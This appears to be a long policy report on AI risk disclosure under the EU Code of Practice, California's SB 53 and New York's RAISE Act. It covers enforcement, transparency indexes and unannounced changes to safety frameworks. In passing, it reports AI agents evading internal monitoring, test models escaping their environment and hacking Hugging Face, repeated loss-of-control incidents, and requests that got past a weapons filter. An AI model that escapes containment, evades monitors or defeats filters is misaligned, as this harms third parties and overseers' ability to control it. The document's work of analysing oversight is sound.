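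This rule is easier to check than a rating in words, since the safeguards are either in place or not. It also puts the burden of proof in the right place. But readers don't learn how close the model came to the threshold, or how much risk remained after the safeguards. Rounding up also becomes harder near the top of the scale, where the safeguards for the next level may be very expensive or may not exist.

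Google DeepMind builds a margin into its tests by setting alert thresholds below the "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, so that it gets a warning before a model reaches one. In 2025, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google wrote that models might reach that level in the "foreseeable future", and that it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

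An early warning is more useful than a last-minute judgement if the threshold is low enough. The card did not show how many months of progress separated the alert from the critical level, and "foreseeable future" could mean three months or three years. The range of dates that the Code calls for in Measure 1.1 would fill this gap.

### Whether to put numbers on the risk

People often interpret probability words differently without noticing. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Members of a company's board who approve a "low" risk may also have different probabilities in mind.

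*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Siméon Campos and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should state how much risk they will tolerate, preferably as a probability and a severity, and derive their capability limits from that tolerance. Numbers would let outsiders see whether one company accepts ten times as much risk as another. They would also make it harder for a company to relax its standards gradually while still calling the risk "low".

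The argument against stating risk estimates as numbers is that nobody knows the right numbers. In 1975, a large US government study calculated the chance of a serious nuclear reactor accident and presented it as tiny. A 1978 review found that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and in January 1979 the nuclear regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. AI developers have even less evidence to base estimates on, because they lack decades of equipment records and their product changes every few months.

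Experience wouldn't correct a bad estimate quickly either. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe is about 90% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 99% if it is 0.1%, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone decide which estimate was right. Developers also have an incentive to choose low numbers, since one that writes "2%" and releases the model anyway has created evidence for a future lawsuit.

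*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but not yet relying on them to make release decisions. Similarly, the Code, which Anderljung later helped to draft, requires tiers to refer to capabilities and allows them to include risk estimates as well.

The nuclear study also suggests that the process of estimating a risk can be more useful than the estimate itself. Its engineers had to trace how accidents could happen, and they found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault, and operators made it worse. A developer that breaks its own estimate into parts may likewise discover that most of the risk depends on one untested filter.

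Requiring numerical estimates makes sense wherever the outcome will soon be known. A developer can estimate the chance that an outsider will defeat its filter within six months, or that its next model will reach a higher tier by June. Regulators can compare many such forecasts with what happened and learn which companies tend to be overconfident. For the chance of a catastrophe, a wide range with reasons is better than a single figure or an undefined word. A company that prefers words should state the probability range each one covers, and the ranges have to suit the stakes. Climate scientists use "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10%, but a 10% chance of a catastrophe would be alarming.

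A developer could write: "We think the chance that our model causes a catastrophe in the next year is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200. Most of that range comes from doubt about whether our monitoring would catch a model that was hiding its behaviour." The figures might be badly wrong, but a board member who thinks 1 in 200 is too high can object before the release, and an outside reviewer knows to start with the monitoring.

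## Who receives the information, and what happens if it is withheld or false

If a developer estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200, who receives that estimate differs between Europe and California. In Europe, a company that has signed the Code of Practice gives the AI Office the full estimate and the reasoning behind it, but may publish very little. In California, a large developer publishes a summary, and no official automatically receives the full estimate and reasoning.

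### Europe's confidential report

Under Measure 7.7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they put the model on the market. They may redact only what national security law requires. A signatory can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the signatory promptly sends an interim report explaining why it finds the risk acceptable. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the test results.

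Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report when something seriously undermines the case for release, such as a near miss involving a similar model. If the signatory is changing the model, it must finish the update before putting the changed version on the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will be out within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

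Few companies would willingly publish everything in a Model Report. The report must describe the limitations of the company's safeguards, the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how its next models may differ from its current ones. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives.

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove details to protect their safeguards and sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

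The wording lets the signatory make the first judgement about what is necessary, which leaves a reluctant company room to publish late or publish little. It could argue that nobody else needs a summary once the AI Office has the full report. That argument is weak for a new frontier model, because outsiders often find mistakes that the developer and its regulator have missed, and they can't check results they haven't seen.

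### California's public report

Under the text of SB 53 that the California Legislature passed, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns risk, so a company with $400 million in revenue could release one of the world's most capable models and comply without publishing any test results.

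Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under their own frameworks. A developer that used no outside evaluators would satisfy the requirement about their involvement by saying so.

A company that uses a model only internally owes no public report on it, even if the model writes most of the company's code. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law.

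Developers may redact the documents they publish where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A useful note might read:

> We removed two paragraphs describing requests that got past our weapons filter, because attackers could copy them.

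The reader at least learns that the filter has a known weakness. However, SB 53 requires only summaries, and a company can leave those two paragraphs out of its summary. The company then doesn't have to redact anything or write a note.

### False statements and penalties

SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

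The exception applies only if the company sincerely believed its statement and the belief was reasonable. Suppose a company reports that its filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, but the true figure is 70%. If the company tested the filter thoroughly and attackers later found a new trick, the exception should protect it. If the company tested only 20 easy requests, it may have sincerely believed the figure and still be liable, because relying on such a small test was unreasonable.

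Under SB 53, only large frontier developers can be fined for false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents or failures to follow their own frameworks. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller company that lies about catastrophic risk also breaks SB 53, but California would have to use another law to penalize it, such as its general ban on unfair business practices.

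New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

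New York's law is stronger in one respect. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, can adopt rules to implement the act. SB 53 gives California's agencies no such general power. If companies publish empty summaries, New York's office may be able to specify what a summary must contain, while California would probably have to amend its law.

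The European fines are far larger than California's $1 million. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million.

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. It can also request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. A provider risks a fine if it ignores a formal request for information or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

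National authorities will enforce the rules for high-risk systems, such as a hospital's hiring tool. Once those rules apply, a vendor that fails to supply proper instructions for use will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a vendor with a turnover of €10 million would face a fine of at most €300,000.

| Disclosure | Main recipient | What the developer may withhold | Maximum penalty |
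|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report under the EU Code | AI Office | Only what national security law requires | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | Trade secrets and details that could harm security or public safety | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| SB 53 summaries on internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anything left out of the summary, provided the result isn't misleading | $1 million per violation |
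| RAISE Act transparency report | The public | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Who checks

A penalty for false statements deters a company only if somebody is likely to notice them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, called its approach "trust but verify". However, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

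SB 53's whistleblower provisions also have gaps. They protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act, but not to journalists. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who sees that a published safety claim is false does not get the new protections, although California's general whistleblower law still covers her if she reports a violation of SB 53.

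Legislators have repeatedly considered mandatory outside evaluation and dropped it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. New York removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois has kept one in its frontier AI law, SB 315.

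California has since begun to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from assessing whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 53 still doesn't require companies to hire an auditor, though the registry should help them find a qualified one.

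*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, likewise concludes that California needs stronger evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. The study still defends the law as a first step because governments need evidence about the risks before they can write good rules, and companies hold much of that evidence.

### Voluntary reports and embedded evaluators

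Companies also disclose information that no law requires. In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers, and the first 20 reports appeared that April.

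Companies all answer the same questions, which makes it easy to compare how they describe their practices. But most of the questions are about the company as a whole, so a company can explain how it tests its models without giving a result for any of them. The OECD doesn't verify the answers, and the framework has no penalty for false ones.

Embedded evaluators can check a company's claims from inside. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

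OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

A request to delay a report is weaker than a veto, but an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may find it hard to refuse. Delay also matters more in AI than in most industries. If a company replaces its model every four months, a report that arrives three months late will mostly describe a model that is about to be replaced.

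Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners have a legal right to be there and can demand documents, but their findings are usually secret, and a US bank is not even allowed to publish its own supervisory rating. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings but works inside Anthropic by agreement. The Code of Practice modestly supports publication by outsiders. Signatories must include any available reports from their external evaluators in the Model Report, and the evaluators still decide whether to publish them.

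An investigation at OpenAI showed how useful deep access can be. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes three weeks of tests by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. They also found that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. An accurate summary of OpenAI's monitoring policy could have omitted both facts.

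### The US federal government

At the federal level, developers mostly disclose test results by agreement. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to CSIS, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

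The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has sometimes acted as if one existed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

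Officials have also refused to disclose details of the framework itself, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify than secrecy about a dangerous test result, because outsiders who don't know the procedure cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally or what a company must show before it can release a model.

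*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how the government would get its information and what it could do with it. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would provide for evaluations without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. A company that withheld a test result could lose weeks of sales while the regulator waited for the result, which would probably worry the company more than a $1 million fine. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials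 could look for test results themselves. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The Great American AI Act, another discussion draft, would preempt for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It could weaken SB 53 and the RAISE Act before any of the other proposals replaced them.

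### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards to prevent the model from acting on its own against the company's wishes. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it was "confident in our compliance". The Attorney General does not appear to have sought a penalty.

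In a much more serious event in July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack triggered none of California's disclosure rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

The gap comes from the definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Deception by a model counts only if it targets the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially increases catastrophic risk. The models were also still in testing, so OpenAI was not yet required to provide a transparency report on them.

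The EU's Code of Practice deals with such attacks more directly. It has signatories report serious cybersecurity breaches, normally within five days of learning that the model was involved. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The company wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise confidential information.

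California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models and failed to follow its own internal policies.

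The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from the investigation. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports.

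Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's caption does not cite SB 53. The older laws have practical advantages for him because they apply whether or not an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, and he can ask a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. The unfair competition law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a separate violation for each person misled.

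The Florida Attorney General's Office has also sued OpenAI under a general law, the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT. The European Commission does not appear to have announced a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model in the first four months of its new powers.

### Public or confidential

Suppose a developer discovers that requests in one uncommon language get past its weapons filter 12% of the time. The AI Office needs to know, because the developer's case for release may depend on that filter. If the developer published the name of the language, attackers would know what to try. It could safely publish the failure rate and the date by which it expects to fix the problem.

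Confidentiality can also make reports more candid. If journalists and rivals will read a safety team's report, the company's lawyers will probably edit it first. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional mistake generally avoid a penalty, and NASA publishes the lessons without names. The Code of Practice offers a much more limited reassurance by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

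California will try something similar from January 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised and combined information about incidents. Anonymity will be harder to protect than in aviation, which has thousands of pilots, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Readers will often be able to guess which company an incident involved, so the office may have to leave out the details that would make the report useful.

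Companies' claims about trade secrets deserve more scepticism when they cover test results than when they cover detailed training data. At the end of 2025, xAI sued to block a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A rival could learn something valuable from a detailed list of training data. It would learn much less from hearing that a filter failed in 12% of tests, although the company's customers might learn a lot.

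The main argument for publication is that a confidential report has very few readers. The AI Office has to read reports from every signatory with a systemic-risk model, and California's emergency agency spends much of its time on wildfires and earthquakes. The public includes researchers, competitors and critics with time to look for inconsistencies. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report on the new model, which allowed outsiders to compare them.

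Published reports also reach people who can act without a regulator. Brookings expects transparency reports to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. A vendor choosing a language model for its hiring tool could use these reports to compare developers, but it could not use a Model Report held in the AI Office's files.

The two systems would work better together. Developers should publish test results and failure rates. The regulator could read the rest and state publicly whether the published summary is fair, similar to how the STREAM standard handles dangerous details. The AI Office is well placed to do this because it holds the unredacted version. In California, companies keep that version to themselves unless the Attorney General demands it.

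### Whether liability makes companies vague

A company worried about lawsuits has two ways to describe the same filter:

> We maintain robust safeguards against misuse.

> In June, our filter blocked 1,900 of 2,000 harmful requests. We did not test it on requests in languages other than English.

The second statement is much more informative, but it is also easier to prove false. US courts often dismiss claims based on statements like the first because they consider such statements "puffery", praise too general for anyone to rely on. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer the first. Such a lawyer would also prefer vague wording in a safety framework, because SB 53 makes large developers keep the promises they write down. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's ambiguous wording gave it a defence that a clear promise would not have.

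SB 53's own penalties are probably too small to have much effect either way. If a company thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being unlawfully misleading and a 20% chance of being challenged successfully if it is, the expected penalty is at most

$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$20{,}000.$$

SB 53's penalty for a false statement would be small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The company has more reason to worry about lawsuits under other laws, in which shareholders, injured people and state attorneys general could all quote the statement. SB 53's good-faith exception does not apply to those lawsuits.

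Vague statements carry risks too. In its complaint, California challenges OpenAI's general assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. If the state wins on that point, companies may decide that publishing a test result with its date and limits is safer than making a broad promise. But a court could find the assurances too general to mislead anyone, which would encourage companies to write more of them.

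Lawmakers can reduce the advantage of vague statements by specifying what a report must contain. If SB 53 required the number of tests, the number of failures and the date, leaving them out would itself be a violation. The AI Act already comes close to this with its fines for "incomplete" information, but these apply to responses to formal requests, so they may not cover a Model Report that a company submits under a voluntary code. The AI Office could remove the doubt by formally requesting the same information.

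Honest estimates need protection as well, or companies will stop publishing them. US securities law has protected many corporate forecasts since 1995 if they come with "meaningful cautionary statements", and companies have responded with pages of standard warnings. An exception for AI risk estimates should require more. It could protect a developer whose estimate proves wrong only if the developer had published the evidence behind it and the main reason it might fail. The company that reported 1,900 blocked requests would be protected if attackers switched to Portuguese, because it had disclosed that it tested only in English.

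## What developers disclose in practice

Most published test results consist of a score and little else. Few are as specific as "our filter blocked 1,900 of 2,000 harmful requests, all in English". Several research teams have counted what developers and evaluators publish, but some of the most striking percentages partly reflect how the teams collected their data.

### Missing details in test results

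*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers public test results for language models and flags what information is missing from each. To decide what information should accompany a result, the team screened 748 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations from 52 of them, and interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or rely on them, including government staff. From this they derived a form with 28 fields, which software fills in from existing databases. By June 2026 the system covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

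Almost none of the results came with enough information to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, the researchers looked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits, such as a cap on time or steps. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and every agent result lacked both the plan and the limits. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

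An empty field means that the database lacks the information, but someone may still have published it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared repository that the results come from. In May, 71% of its entries came from alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, which report results in many formats that software reads badly. A developer may well have stated the temperature in an appendix that no program picked up. Outside evaluators may also share machine-readable logs more often, which would explain part of the gap between them and developers.

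The study's documentation figure needs even more caution. The median benchmark had three of the 28 fields filled in (10.7%). But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching "benchmark card", an automatically written description that supplies many of the fields. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The median is therefore low mostly because two-thirds of the benchmarks had no card yet, and their makers may have documented them well elsewhere.

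Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, so readers usually have nothing to compare a score with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 points in 94 of 181 cases. Chance accounts for some of these differences, but it can't account for differences this large in half the cases. Two runs of a model that averages 80% on 198 questions, with the mix of easy and uncertain questions described earlier, would differ by more than 5 points roughly 15% of the time.

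One website gives GPT-5's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 as 84.7%, and another gives it as 98.9%. Two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so they may not have tested the same one. Batzner and colleagues report that an older Llama model had published scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on the same benchmark because the evaluators used different testing software. A 95% confidence interval around either score would not have reflected the effect of the software.

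Margins of error are an optional field in these records. The closest available measure of how often they are reported is the completion rate for a related field, the sample size behind an uncertainty estimate. Batzner and colleagues found that this field was filled in 30% of the time, on average, across 31 reporting formats. The average gives a small leaderboard as much weight as a source with 160,000 results, so the share of all results with the field filled in could be quite different.

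*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed 22 studies that evaluated AI for hiring and found 28 reports of results using the metrics of interest. Of these reports, 21 gave single figures with no measure of variability, and only four included a measure of variability for every result.

### Transparency scores for companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover much more than test results, including the water used in training and the protection of whistleblowers. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies then had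 a week to respond to their draft scores.

The companies scored about 41 out of 100 on average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed that tests existed far more often than they disclosed the information needed to check those tests.

| Information disclosed about the company's main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
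| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

The difference between the first row and the fourth makes sense, since a high capability score helps sell a model, while a bad result on a risk test may be used in a lawsuit. Some companies may also have lost a point because of timing. Google, for example, received no credit for publishing risk results at release, and its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out about three weeks after the model.

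None of the 100 indicators covers margins of error, so a company could score 100 without publishing one. The indicators also carry equal weight, so a company gains as much from disclosing its water use as from disclosing whether it tested for dangerous capabilities. IBM deserves its score for openness, but the individual indicators, not the total, are useful to a reader who wants to know how likely a model is to help somebody build a weapon.

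The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The rise is easier to interpret than the fall because the first two editions used the same 100 indicators. All eight developers scored in both editions improved, by 19 points on average, according to the Stanford CRFM team that runs the index. For 2025, the team kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. It also scored a different set of companies, and half as many submitted reports as in 2024. The 17-point fall therefore doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed. Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not for its 2025 model.

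### Elicitation and outside testing in system cards

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues compared a draft of the EU's Code of Practice with companies' published policies and model cards, before the Code's duties applied. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This was evidence that the Code required little that was entirely new. But a relevant passage might be a promise or cover only part of a measure, so the finding did not show that five companies were already following each one.

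In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared what eight developers had reported about particular models with the Code's provisions on elicitation and outside testing. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported any elicitation methods. The comparison lists these methods as "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

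| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Five on a long virology test | Twelve on hacking challenges | 10 to 50 on hacking tests; 50 on tests of deception |
| Other elicitation | Tools, longer reasoning, prompts revised after failures, versions trained not to refuse | Tools, versions trained not to refuse, custom prompts | Tools, software that lets the model plan and reflect, time budgets |
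| Named outside testers | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Nine, including METR and Apollo Research | None |
| Longest continuous outside access before release | Not listed | Two to three weeks | Three to five weeks |

These entries are more informative than most of the results in the Evaluation Cards database, but they have gaps. OpenAI did not specify in its system card which evaluations used some of the techniques, so a reader can't tell whether a low score came from a fully elicited model. Google paid outside organisations for testing, but its own staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports, which is a weaker check than having the outside organisations publish their own conclusions.

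Naming the testers also matters. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that outside evaluators had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, with no filters, and had finished before the company deployed it widely to its own staff. OpenAI's testers had at most three weeks and finished after wide internal deployment. xAI did better on these answers, but it didn't name its evaluators, whereas METR published a full public report on GPT-5.

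METR's report also includes an error bar, which is often missing elsewhere. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, which matters if a safety case depends on the model failing at tasks that take a person a few hours.

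Developers have been more willing to express doubts in words than in numbers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all stated doubts about their models' dangerous capabilities, but none gave a probability.

The blank entries in the institute's comparison don't prove that anyone broke the Code. Four of the eight models came out before August 2025, when the EU's duties on models began to apply, and Meta had not signed the Code. A blank could mean that a company elicits its models' capabilities badly, or that it does this well but doesn't write about it. Either way, readers have no reason to trust a low score.

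By July 2026 OpenAI had moved into first place for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) because of its wider range of evaluations and more varied outside testing, although Anthropic remained first overall. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that none of the nine companies earned better than a C+, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Mistral has signed the Code of Practice, so signing has not guaranteed a respectable public record. However, the grade covers governance and research as well as disclosure, and Mistral may have told the AI Office things it has not made public.

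### Changes that developers don't announce

Compliance with the Code is hard to study from outside because the Model Reports are confidential. SB 53's reports are public, but nobody appears to have published a systematic check of a sample of them against the statute. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) assessed the law's text instead and concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That is slightly too harsh, since large developers must also summarise the results of their risk assessments.

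The best compliance evidence so far concerns the safety frameworks in which companies set out those intentions. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, the scope of a commitment or how binding it was. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

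Under Zhu's strict standard, 64% of the material changes were silent (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). For example, if a company replaces "we will test every three months" with "we will test regularly" and announces that it has "updated the testing section", the change counts as silent because the reader doesn't learn that the commitment got weaker. A more lenient standard counts this change as disclosed because the company mentioned the section. Under that standard, 30% of changes were silent.

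Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, against 52% of the strengthenings, so a reader who relied on their announcements would get too favourable a picture. This doesn't prove that anyone was hiding bad news. Staff who write announcements naturally mention what they are proud of, and a company may drop a commitment because it found a better method.

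One of Anthropic's Claude models classified the changes, including those to Anthropic's own framework. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries, and no second person coded them independently. Three further runs of the model agreed closely with one another on which changes were material, but they could share a bias. These limits make the exact percentages less certain than the finding that many changes go unmentioned.

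Developers vary a lot in how they disclose revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, so readers can see every change to the text. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic is less open about its Frontier Compliance Framework. It lists the changes across four versions but has removed the first three from its website, so outsiders cannot check the list. Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with different text under the same web address or version label.

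When a company publishes a materially changed framework, SB 53 requires it to justify the revision, but a justification can easily omit many of the changes. Zhu argues that the law should also require a list of the changes. This would take companies very little effort, because any word processor can compare two documents, and it would have helped with every version in the study. A short list of material changes should accompany the full comparison, because companies could otherwise hide a weakened threshold among minor corrections.

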